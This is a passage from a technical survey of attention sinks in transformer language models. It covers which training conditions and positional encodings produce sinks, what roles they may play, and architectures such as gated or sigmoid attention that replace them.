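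### What training must supply

Gu and colleagues trained a series of small models, changing one condition at a time from a standard version, to find out which conditions produce sinks. The standard version follows the LLaMA design with RoPE, has about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, and was trained on 5 billion tokens. After training, 18.2% of its heads have a sink at the first token when tested on texts with no BOS token.

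Attention sinks appear only after a lot of successful training. In the standard model, they emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened them, even when extra training steps were added to compensate. Batch size made no difference. Models trained repeatedly on a small amount of text, as little as 50 million tokens, had no sinks.

Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, has a less regular effect. Without it, 15.2% of heads had sinks. The rate rose to 41.1% at a decay of 0.5, then fell to almost zero at 5.0, where the model had learned very little. Sinks can therefore form without weight decay, although a moderate amount makes them more common.

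The training data can move the sink. Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of each training sequence with a random one, and the sink rate rose to 27.0%. When they randomised the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second position, which had a sink rate of 14.1%, compared with 2.0% for the first. Keeping a fixed token in the second or third position also moved the sink there from the first. Xiao and colleagues had argued that first tokens become sinks because all later tokens can attend to them. These results only partly fit that argument, because the second or third token can become the sink even though slightly fewer positions can attend to it.

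The loss function matters too. Gu and colleagues trained models to predict only the text after a short prefix, whose tokens could all attend to each other. The sink then fell on a token within the prefix, but not always the first. In another experiment, each token could attend only to a limited window of earlier tokens. Tokens whose window included the start of the text used it as a sink, but for later tokens, the earliest token in the window usually did not become a sink instead. This fits the account based on unmixed states, because the earliest token in a later window already contains information from the tokens before it. It also helps explain why the first experiment in StreamingLLM failed, since the window contained no replacement for the lost sink.

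Gu and colleagues next gave each head extra parameters that could replace the first token:

| Addition to each head | Heads with a sink at the addition | Heads with a sink at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.8% | 0.04% |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0% |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% |

All four models predicted text about equally well. A key can fully take over as the sink even if attending to it retrieves no information, so the sink acts as a bias on the attention logits. The models with learned keys also had no massive activations, which suggests that models develop massive activations to produce such a key when the architecture doesn't provide one. Four times as many heads used the built-in sink as used the first token as a sink in the standard model. Many heads in the standard model may therefore have had a use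 for a sink that training had not yet produced.

The short value vector also matters. When Gu and colleagues fixed the added value at a large vector instead of zero, the sinks moved back to the first token. In one version, the sink rate was 1.5% at the added key and 25.9% at the first token.

The last set of experiments replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1 separately. The weights in a row therefore do not have to sum to one and can all be close to zero. With sigmoid attention, the sink rate fell to 0.4%, and validation loss, the error on text outside the training set, was 3.70, compared with 3.73 for softmax. When Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that each row summed to one again, the sink rate rose to 30.2%. This suggests that the sink rate fell because the weights no longer had to sum to one, rather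 than because of the shape of the sigmoid function.

Gu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with models of 1 billion parameters. Softmax attention gave a sink rate of 45.1% and a loss of 3.07, while sigmoid attention gave 2.5% and 3.10. The larger sigmoid model also had no massive activations. Because sigmoid weights have no fixed total, they had to divide the weights by their sum when measuring sinks, so the rates measure how attention is distributed, not its total amount.

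### How far sinks depend on positional encoding

A transformer doesn't need a positional encoding to form a sink at the first token. Gu and colleagues trained their standard model with six ways of representing position, including none:

| Positional encoding | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Sinusoidal absolute | 32.7% | 3.74 |
| Learned absolute | 33.1% | 3.79 |
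| Relative bias | 35.5% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| RoPE | 18.2% | 3.73 |

The NoPE model has slightly more sinks than the RoPE model, so the causal mask can be enough to make the first position different. ALiBi's distance penalty works against attention to the first token, but sinks still form, perhaps mostly in the heads with shallow slopes. The higher rates for absolute embeddings suggest that the encoding can affect how many heads have sinks, although the relative-bias model trained so poorly that its rate is weak evidence.

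Repeating one token throughout a text shows more clearly which models use their positional encoding to find the first position. If a model adds no position embeddings to its input, all the value vectors in the first layer are identical, so any weighted average of them is the same vector. Every position then has the same hidden state as the first, so all of them develop massive activations and attention spreads out over them. Gu and colleagues prove this for NoPE, relative bias, ALiBi and RoPE. The sink rate on such texts was zero in the Mistral and LLaMA models they tested, but still 62% in GPT2-XL, because GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position.

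Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, uses these vectors. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, or bias, to every query. If $q_i$ is the part of the query that depends on the text and $b$ is the bias, then

$$(q_i+b)\cdot k_j=q_i\cdot k_j+b\cdot k_j .$$

The last term does not contain i, so it raises or lowers the score of token j by the same amount for every token that attends to it, as a vertical line requires. In most of the deeper layers, this term is much larger for the first token than for any other.

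The first token becomes an attention sink because the first layer's feed-forward network turns its position embedding into a vector with massive activations in three coordinates, 138, 378 and 447. The key matrices of later layers map these coordinates to a direction that matches the query bias. The corresponding vectors at all other positions point away from the bias.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part by changing it while the model ran on 300 inputs of 40 tokens, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each input gave to the first position:

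| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's embedding | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position embeddings at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
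| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 |
| Set the three key-matrix columns for the massive coordinates to zero | 0.367 |
| Set three random key-matrix columns to zero | 0.563 |

If attention were spread evenly, the first position would receive about 0.034 of it, so two of the changes to the position signal remove the sink entirely, even though the first token can still attend only to itself. Erasing the word at the first position has no effect on the sink. GPT-2's sink therefore depends on its positional encoding, and the causal mask alone does not produce it. Removing the query bias leaves considerable attention at the first position, so other parts of the model must also contribute, as Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge.

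Each part of this circuit is missing from some other model that still has sinks. Many models have no query bias, other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks, and Gu's NoPE models have no position embeddings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training builds a sink from whatever components the architecture has. It can therefore be true both that NoPE models have sinks and that GPT-2 loses its sink when its position embeddings are removed. The NoPE models could learn another way to form sinks during training, but GPT-2 was altered after training and had no chance to adapt.

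Models with RoPE also differ in how much their sinks depend on the BOS token. Peng and colleagues removed this token from the input of several models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overall sink rate fell only from 93.7% to 89.4%, and from the third layer onwards it did not change. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, it fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. Llama's sink forms at the first position whatever token is there, while Mistral's depends almost entirely on the BOS token. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens can no longer attend to the first one, but they have not trained models to test this explanation.

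According to Yang and Song's summary, *What Are You Sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) argues for a geometric account in which sink tokens are reference frames that anchor the space of hidden states. A reference point has to stay the same across texts, and the first token's key is nearly fixed. However, such a key would also suit a head that simply places unused attention on the first token, so its stability does not favour the geometric account over simpler ones. A fixed point also does not require a particular positional encoding, since GPT-2 gets one from a position embedding, Llama from the causal mask and Mistral from a special token.

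### When sinks form during training

Gu's small models developed sinks within about 2 billion tokens, but larger models can take much longer. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed three open models with about 1 billion active parameters through ten saved versions each, counting first-token heads with the ratio rule from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. In Pythia 1B, their share rose gradually, from 11% at 6 billion tokens to 46% at 80 billion and 58% at the end of training. In OLMo 1B, it was zero at 52 billion tokens and 7% at 117 billion, then jumped to 70% at 264 billion. In OLMoE, which trained on the same data as OLMo but sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, the share rose gradually to 76%. The training data alone therefore does not determine whether the change is sudden.

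Peng and colleagues found that a BOS token speeds up sink formation. After 20 billion tokens, a model of about 1 billion parameters had a sink rate of 36% if its training sequences began with BOS and 10% if they did not. After 100 billion tokens, the rates were 77% with BOS and 80% without. They suggest that BOS makes prediction at position zero easier, because the best guess for the first real token is the same for every text. Without BOS, the model must learn to predict the second token from whatever token comes first, which interferes with forming the sink.

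Xu also compared sinks with induction heads. At 23 billion tokens, OLMo had at least three induction heads and no first-token heads, so the two clearly form at different times. The evidence from the other models is weaker. Xu reports a twentyfold gap for OLMoE, but this compares when the first few induction heads appear with when half of all heads attend to the first token. Some first-token heads already existed in the earliest available version of OLMoE. In Pythia, both kinds first appear in the same saved version. Xu also reports that once a head becomes a sink it stays one, while many early induction heads later lose their function.

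Sinks formed first in OLMo's middle layers and then spread outwards. When nine of the 16 heads in the fifth layer attended to the first token, none in the third layer did. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with the Pythia-410M design, where attention to the first token grew most in the middle and late layers.

Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers of any model at any time and concludes that the architecture prevents them. Results from Llama suggest that they may instead be missing because Xu's test sequences start with filler tokens rather than BOS. Peng and colleagues give the average sink rate for Llama-3.1-8B over all 32 layers, all but the first, and all but the first two. These averages imply that, with a BOS token, about 37% of the heads in the first layer and 99% of those in the second have a sink. Without BOS, almost none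 of the heads in these layers do. BOS is recognisable from the start, but it may take two layers to identify an ordinary first token, and heads cannot use that token as a sink any earlier.

### Sinks at other tokens

Other tokens can also become sinks. Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at the first period or line break as well as at the first token, and that these later tokens also attract a large share of attention. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes secondary sinks in 11 model families. They appear mainly in the middle layers, receive less attention than the BOS token and can disappear after a few layers. In larger models, they appear and disappear at more predictable depths.

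*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks can act as local sinks but often also collect information from the words before them. A high attention weight on a period therefore doesn't show whether the head is using it as a sink or reading a summary of the sentence. The first token has no earlier words to collect information from. Some newer models have a learned parameter in each head to take up unused attention, but the first token can still receive substantial attention, as in DeepSeek-V4.

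Models without a causal mask have sinks too, such as the separator tokens in BERT and background patches in image models. In diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several rounds and let tokens attend in both directions, the sinks can move between rounds. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that they often fall on whitespace or on the mask tokens that stand for words the model has not yet filled in.

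## What attention sinks do, and what happens without them

A sink at the first token changes how much a head writes, even though the token itself contributes almost nothing. If BOS has a weight of $a$ and a value vector close to zero, the head's weighted average is

$$r_i\approx(1-a)\,m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the average the head would compute from the other tokens alone. In the row for "sat" in the five-token matrix, BOS has a weight of 0.73, so the head writes about 27% of that average. With a weight of 0.99 on BOS, it would write 1%. Researchers disagree about why training so often makes this multiplier small. A head may have nothing useful to add, the model may need to stop its tokens from becoming too similar, or it may need to control the size of a head's output. Another group of researchers argues that sinks also carry information.

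### Heads that switch on and off

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) calls a head active when it adds a significant amount to the residual stream and dormant when it adds very little. The same head can be active on one kind of text and dormant on another. The paper's clearest example is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, which attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia passages but to a variety of tokens in code. When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, the model's predictions became much worse on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia.

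They reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer model with a single head. The training text used 64 characters, and the next character usually depended only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. But after the triggers "t", "e" and the space, the next character copied the one before the trigger. The feed-forward network can predict ordinary characters by itself, but copying requires attention. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and mostly to BOS elsewhere. Removing the head broke the copying but did not affect the other predictions.

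The sink kept growing after the model had learned the task. Both kinds of prediction were close to the best possible after 1,000 training steps, but BOS's advantage in the attention logits only levelled off at around 100,000 steps. Guo and colleagues explain this as mutual reinforcement. A short value vector makes BOS a harmless place to put attention, so training raises its logit. More attention to BOS then makes any remaining content in its value vector more disruptive, so training shortens the vector further. In a simplified version of the model, the benefit of raising the logit advantage $\alpha$ falls off exponentially, which gives slow growth:

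$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\propto e^{-2\alpha}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha(t)\approx\tfrac12\log t .$$

Each tenfold increase in training time therefore adds about 1.15 to the advantage. The 7-billion-parameter model OLMo developed in a similar way. In layer 24, the first token and the period came to receive 90% to 100% of attention, while their value vectors shrank. This measurement used one short prompt about summer and winter, so it shows that the process can occur in a large model, but not how general it is.

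Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe another head of this type in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head changes the current token's representation a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly at all when it attends to BOS.

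### When softmax makes a sink necessary

These heads use a sink to keep their output near zero. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a sink is the only way to do this in one simple task. Each sequence contains BOS, one trigger at a random position, and ordinary tokens. The trigger and the ordinary tokens have random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding BOS. At every other position, it must output zero. Three coordinates mark each token as BOS, trigger or ordinary, so the model doesn't have to learn to recognise them.

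A sequence of three tokens, BOS, z and the trigger t, is enough to see why a sink is needed:

1. BOS can only attend to itself and must output zero, so its transformed value vector must be zero.
2. The output at z is then the weight on z multiplied by z's own transformed value vector. This must also be zero, so either the weight or the vector is zero.
3. At the trigger, the correct output is (z + t)/2, which changes with z. If the value vector were zero for every z, the model could not produce this.
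4. The weight on z must therefore be zero, which leaves all of the attention on BOS.

The full theorem allows for small errors. For any attention level below 1, a one-layer softmax model with a small enough worst-case error must, with high probability, give BOS at least that much attention at all non-trigger positions. The theorem doesn't specify how small the error has to be. The proof also covers other attention mechanisms whose weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount, as long as inserting a token never increases another token's weight.

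ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and does not make the weights sum to one, can solve the task exactly without attending to BOS. Ran-Milo trained softmax and ReLU models on sequences of 16 tokens. The softmax model gave BOS nearly all of its attention at non-trigger positions, while the ReLU model gave it almost none.

The theorem assumes layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks. For models with several layers, it guarantees a sink only in some layer and at some non-trigger position. Two heads in the same layer could avoid the sink by averaging the same tokens at non-trigger positions and writing the results with opposite signs, so that they cancel. At the trigger, one head could attend to BOS, leaving the other's average intact. Training did not produce this solution in Ran-Milo's two-layer model with two heads per layer, where every head developed a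 strong sink. In a model with four layers of four heads each, at least one head had no sink.

Guo's simplified model has equally good solutions with and without a large sink, which seems to contradict the theorem. In the solutions without a large sink, the value vector of BOS cancels the average of the other tokens. This works only because Guo and colleagues assume that the mix of characters is the same at every position. In real text the average keeps changing, so a fixed vector cannot cancel it. Real heads also don't have to output exactly zero, so the theorem supports the idea that sinks help heads output almost nothing, but it doesn't show how strong the sinks must be in a language model.

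### Limiting how far information spreads

Barbero and colleagues consider the whole network rather than a single head. Each attention layer averages information from several tokens, and repeated averaging makes the tokens' hidden states more alike. They call this over-mixing and expect it to get worse with more layers and longer texts. BOS attends only to itself, so it cannot pass information from one later token to another. Attention to BOS therefore reduces mixing.

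To make this precise, they ask how much a small change in the input at token i can alter the final hidden state of token j. For a model with L layers, they derive the bound

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)} .$$

Here C limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each path is a route from token i to token j with one step per layer, and each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight on that step, summed over heads, with an extra term for staying at the same token. In a simpler case with one head per layer and no residual stream, if every token gives BOS 80% of its attention, only 20% goes to tokens that could pass on the change. After three layers, the combined weight of the remaining paths is 0.2³ = 0.008, compared with 1 without a sink.

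The formula gives only an upper limit, so Barbero and colleagues also measured the effect in Gemma 7B. They replaced one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" with "best", and recorded how the hidden states changed throughout the model. The change spread much further when they left out BOS, and the attention matrices became smoother. But leaving out BOS can damage a model in other ways. In a small model they had trained with BOS always in first position, leaving it out raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spreading in Gemma may therefore come from running the model on input it was not trained to handle.

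Training new models avoids this problem. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, with different context lengths. Models trained on 128-token contexts had almost no sinks, and the sink rate increased with context length before levelling off. In the Llama 3.1 family, they counted heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average:

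| Model | Layers | Heads | Share of heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

Both trends fit the over-mixing explanation, but heads that switch off could produce them too. A longer text contains more tokens that are irrelevant to a particular head, and a larger model has room for more specialised heads that are rarely needed. The Llama models differ in number of heads as well as depth, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of extra layers.

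Barbero and colleagues also tested whether BOS has a special role. They trained 120-million-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, changing where BOS appeared and whether tokens could attend to earlier documents in the same training sequence:

| Training | Test input | Sink rate at first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention across documents, no BOS | Text only | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Attention across documents, BOS always first | BOS and text | 90.8% | 2.69 |
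| Same model | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Attention within documents, no BOS | Text only | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Attention within documents, BOS before each document | BOS and text | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| Same model | Text only | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Attention within documents, BOS always first | BOS and text | 90.6% | 2.67 |
| Same model | Text only | 0.00% | 7.78 |

A model can use any first token as a sink, but one trained with BOS always in first position depends on BOS. Among the models that attended only within documents, the sink rate ranged from 28% to 91% with no difference in loss, which is a problem for the over-mixing explanation. If these models needed first-token sinks to prevent over-mixing, those with lower sink rates should have had higher loss, unless they limited mixing in some other way.

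### Controlling the size of other features

A head can also be partly active. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that models use sinks to adjust the scale of everything else, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. A BOS weight of 0.5 halves the contribution of the other tokens, and a weight of 0.8 reduces it to a fifth.

They find a similar effect in the normalisation layers. In the models they examined, a few coordinates of the hidden state, which they call residual sinks, are large for almost every token, not only for the sink token. Like massive activations, residual sinks shrink the other coordinates during normalisation. They add little themselves because the learned factors that scale them are very small, such as 0.006 where the average factor is 1.

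Qiu and colleagues capped these large values during training to test whether they are useful. Their standard model had 2 billion parameters, was trained on 120 billion tokens, and reached a peak activation of about 6,000. Training failed with a cap of 100, but with a cap of 1,000 it finished with a loss of 1.970, compared with 1.964 for the uncapped model.

In a follow-up experiment, the model had an explicit gate to scale each head's output. Training then succeeded even with values capped at 10, and the loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960. The model therefore seems to need a way to rescale attention outputs more than it needs the large values. But capping also weakens the massive activations that help form sinks, and without sinks, dormant heads would be unable to keep their outputs near zero. The experiment therefore supports a need for rescaling in general, but it doesn't show that models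 scale heads to intermediate levels as well as switching them off.

### Information at the sink

In *Attention Sinks*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, and the head adds a vector to each of them, all in the same direction. Later layers can use this shared direction as a tag to retrieve the group. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read hidden states, and found that the tags contain information such as whether a statement is true. They report that the mechanism involves more heads in reasoning models. They also find that sinks are just as common in recent models that normalise queries and keys.

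The causal mask prevents BOS from attending to any later token, so its vector contains no information about the text that follows (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026, *BOS Summary*). The vector can still serve as an informative tag if some tokens attend to BOS more than others. If one token gives BOS a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the first receives nine times as much of the vector. Sinks at punctuation marks, by contrast, can contain information from earlier words.

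A stronger objection is that probes show what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The first token's value vector is also usually very short, which limits the size of the tag. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, a built-in sink with its value fixed at zero worked as well as one with a learned value, although a zero vector cannot tag anything. Models can therefore benefit from sinks without using them as tags, but larger models may also use them as tags.

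Zhu and colleagues gave BOS information about the text by letting it attend to the whole prompt in one layer while the model read the prompt. Compared with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for reasoning before the answer, this raised average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks by 1.2 to 1.7 points in each of four models. Later tokens can therefore make some use of information stored at BOS, although the gains are not much larger than the reported standard deviations. The change also weakened the sink and moved attention towards other prompt tokens. This makes sense if heads put unneeded attention on BOS, because a token whose content varies is less suitable for that.

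### Which observations would separate the explanations

Sinks may switch heads off, rescale their outputs or limit mixing. These explanations are compatible, because a small $1-a$ does all three, but they lead to different predictions when the need for only one of these effects changes.

If heads mainly switch on and off, their weights on BOS should cluster near 0 and 1 and change with the content of the text. If models rely on finer rescaling, replacing weights that vary between 0.5 and 0.8 with their average should make predictions worse. If sinks prevent over-mixing, deeper models should have more of them even when each head has the same amount of relevant text to attend to. In that case, a head could also do without a sink by attending to its own token, which brings in nothing from other positions. That would not help a head that needs to write almost nothing, because it would still write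 the token's own value.

One way to test the tagging explanation would be to set the first token's value vector to zero in a trained model, leaving all attention weights unchanged. This would remove the tags without changing how the other tokens are scaled. A large increase in loss would be evidence that the model uses information from the sink.

### Replacing the sink

Methods that discourage attention to BOS but keep the ordinary softmax don't remove the need for a sink. Ran-Milo warns that they may prevent heads from producing near-zero output, or move the sink to another position, head or layer. Architectures that remove the need for a sink usually let a head reduce its output in some other way.

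Gated attention adds a multiplication after the head has computed its weighted average:

$$r_i'=g(x_i)\odot r_i .$$

The gate $g(x_i)$ contains numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the attending token's hidden state, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If the gate is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing, wherever it attends. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no attention sinks in models with this kind of gate after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. This held for both standard models and mixture-of-experts models, the type OLMoE belongs to. The gates also improved performance, partly because they add a nonlinear step to each head, so an improvement in loss doesn't directly measure how much sinks hurt performance.

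Another method adds a learned sink logit $b$ to the softmax denominator:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{l\le i}e^{s_{il}}} .$$

This works like an extra token with a fixed logit and a value vector of zero. In the row for "down" in the five-token matrix, all five logits are 0. With $b=0$, each token receives 1/6 instead of 1/5, so the weights sum to 0.83. If all five logits are −5, the sum falls to 0.03, whereas ordinary softmax would still give each token 0.20. Sok and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant to the denominator, which has the same effect, except that the extra term is fixed instead of learned.

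Sigmoid and ReLU attention do not require attention weights to add up to a fixed total. Both reduce or remove sinks in small models, and Guo and colleagues found that ReLU also prevented the value vector of BOS from shrinking in their copying task. Qiu and colleagues note that with sigmoid attention, head outputs can start out very large and make training unstable.

Qiu and colleagues compared several changes in their 2-billion-parameter model, keeping the number of parameters constant:

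| Model | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax attention | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention and gated normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |
| Standard attention, activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Normalisation layers replaced by a function of each coordinate | 73 | 2.216 |
| Same replacement, with gates in both places | 53 | 1.969 |

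Qiu and colleagues found that suppressing large activations without a substitute made the model worse, most of all when they removed the normalisation layers. Adding gates lowered the peak activation and slightly reduced the loss. Smaller activations also make it easier to store a model's numbers with fewer bits, because a few extreme values no longer stretch the range those bits must cover. With gated normalisation, storing weights and activations in 4 bits lowered benchmark performance by about 1.2 points.

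Some released models already use these methods. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) has gated attention. Its sinks are weaker than those in the other models Qiu and colleagues examined, and its peak activation is 38.5, compared with over 1,000 on the first token of Qwen3-235B-A22B, an ungated model from the same year. OpenAI's GPT-OSS (2025) has learned sink logits, and its real tokens have neither attention sinks nor massive activations. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS both still have residual sinks, so replacing the attention sink does not remove the need for rescaling in the normalisation layers. DeepSeek-V4 (2026) also has a learned sink parameter, but it doesn't fully replace the first token as a sink.

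### Removing sink-heavy heads

In a model that already has sinks, removing the heads that use them does much less damage than removing the token they attend to. Removing a mostly dormant head eliminates only its small output, whereas removing BOS leaves the head in place and increases its output, as in the StreamingLLM experiment. This also fits Oskin's finding that moving sink attention onto recent tokens can be worse than switching a head off.

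Sok and colleagues removed heads one at a time from three models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Removing a head with a high average weight on BOS hardly changed accuracy, while removing one with a low weight sometimes clearly reduced it. The reductions were largest in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads, compared with more than 1,000 in each of the other two models. This pattern was most reliable in the deeper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing heads from some early layers reduced accuracy even though those layers had high BOS weights.

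They then removed many heads at once, starting with those that attend most to BOS. Accuracy here is an average over eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and perplexity measures prediction of Wikipedia text:

| Model | Pruning ratio | Accuracy before → after | Perplexity before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.21 → 11.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.31 → 19.87 |
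| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.18 → 13.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.71 → 20.55 |

At the lower ratio, accuracy fell by less than one point. Llama lost more at 25%, and its MMLU score fell further than its average, from 65.3% to 52.4%. A competing method, which chooses what to remove from the model's weights and activations, kept Llama's perplexity at 10.75 but lowered its average accuracy to 57.2%, so which method does less damage depends on whether it is measured by perplexity or accuracy.

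Sok and colleagues used MMLU questions to select the heads to prune. A head that attends to BOS on these questions may still be active on other text, like the Llama 2 head that is dormant on Wikipedia and active on code. Pruning removes the head for all text, so a high BOS weight on one dataset is not enough to show that a model can do without it.

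## Diagonal heads and why sinks are more common

A head can also stop tokens from mixing without using BOS. If a token attends only to itself, $A_{ii}=1$ and the head's weighted average is the token's own value vector:

$$r_i=v_i=W_V x_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised hidden state and $W_V$ is the value matrix. No information moves between positions, but the head still adds $W_O W_V x_i$ to the residual stream, where $W_O$ is its output matrix. The head applies the same matrices at every position, so it works like a per-token layer. It is weaker than a feed-forward network because it has no nonlinear step and its output spans at most as many dimensions as the value vector has.

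### What heads write about their own token

*Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) uses $v_i$ as a reference direction because a head's average points that way when nothing arrives from other positions. Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, measured the cosine similarity between the actual average $r_i$ and $v_i$ in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The similarity was high and tended to rise with depth. Tokens gave themselves relatively large weights, and value vectors within a sequence tended to point in similar directions. A head can therefore write much of what a diagonal head would write even if its attention matrix shows no clear diagonal.

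Zhai argues that this wastes capacity, because the token's own information already reaches the feed-forward network through the residual stream. He subtracts the part of $r_i$ that lies along $v_i$. If a token attends only to itself, nothing is left after the subtraction, so the diagonal becomes a place to put unneeded attention, as BOS is in an ordinary model. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 0.26 points at 0.7 billion parameters, 1.03 at 1.3 billion and 1.36 at 2.7 billion. The modified model still had lower loss when both versions were given learned sink tokens, so the gain probably doesn't come only from having a new sink. The subtraction also removes anything in other tokens' values that points along $v_i$, so it is hard to tell how much the diagonal itself hurts an ordinary model.

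When one head is diagonal, the other heads can still mix tokens. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) forced the 16th token of texts without BOS to attend only to itself in every layer. That token became a sink with massive activations in all five models tested, although the effect was weaker in Mistral-7B-v0.3.

### How common diagonal heads are

Súkeník and colleagues counted heads that put at least 40% of their attention on the main diagonal when run on children's stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia text and Python code. These made up 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B. The Llama figure is only about six of 1,024 heads, but more than 10% of the heads that are not sinks.

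The number of diagonal heads again depends on the rule used to identify them. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026), the paper that introduced slash heads, lists 77 heads at lag 0 in Gemma 7B, or 17% of its 448 heads. Twelve of them are among the 16 heads in the last layer. Diagonal heads are a minority by both counts.

Diagonals can dominate in other kinds of model. Hankemeier and Schilling (2026), in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, derive a "diagonal attention sink" in models of data that vary over space and time. They treat it as a fault and propose regularisation methods to reduce it.

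### Hard and soft switches

Súkeník and colleagues distinguish two ways for a head to switch off. In a hard attention switch, the head's output is zero for some tokens. In a soft attention switch, the output for those tokens is either zero or the token's own representation, so the head brings in no information from other tokens. Sinks with a zero value vector satisfy both definitions, while diagonals normally satisfy only the soft one.

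In principle, a head could output zero without a sink if a token attended to itself and had a zero value vector, or if it attended to several tokens whose value vectors cancel. Súkeník and colleagues prove that neither works under certain conditions. In their setting, a head must output zero for "dormant" tokens and copy an earlier token for the others, and BOS has a zero value vector.

The first condition is that the head's correct outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs. The value and output matrices then cannot turn any nonzero combination of inputs into zero, so no ordinary token can have a zero value vector. Even a token that is dormant now needs a nonzero value vector, because a later token may need to copy it.

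The second condition prevents the tokens in a sequence from averaging to zero. It requires the tokens in each sequence either to be linearly independent or to all have a positive dot product with some common direction. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) both have a first coordinate of 1, so every weighted average of them does too. The vectors (0, 2) and (0, −2) don't meet the condition, and their average is zero. When both conditions hold, a dormant token must give all its attention to BOS.

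Súkeník and colleagues checked these conditions in trained models. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, the cosine similarity between BOS and the other tokens never rose above zero, so the direction opposite to BOS can serve as the common direction. Value vectors also had very high rank in the middle layers, except in GPT-2 on code with many repeated tokens. But the rank check used texts with no more tokens than a value vector has coordinates. In longer texts, the hidden states can span more dimensions than a single head can output, so the first condition cannot hold exactly.

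The same approach sharpens Ran-Milo's theorem about the trigger task. If the model's worst error η is small enough, every non-trigger token must give BOS at least $1-C\eta$ of its attention, where C depends on the number of coordinates and the distribution of token contents. The limit on attention to other tokens is therefore proportional to the error.

### Whether dense attention makes tokens more alike

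A head that must write nothing needs a hard switch, but preventing over-mixing seems to require only a soft one. Súkeník and colleagues first asked whether spreading attention over many tokens makes their representations more alike, since the residual connection and the value and output matrices could counteract this averaging.

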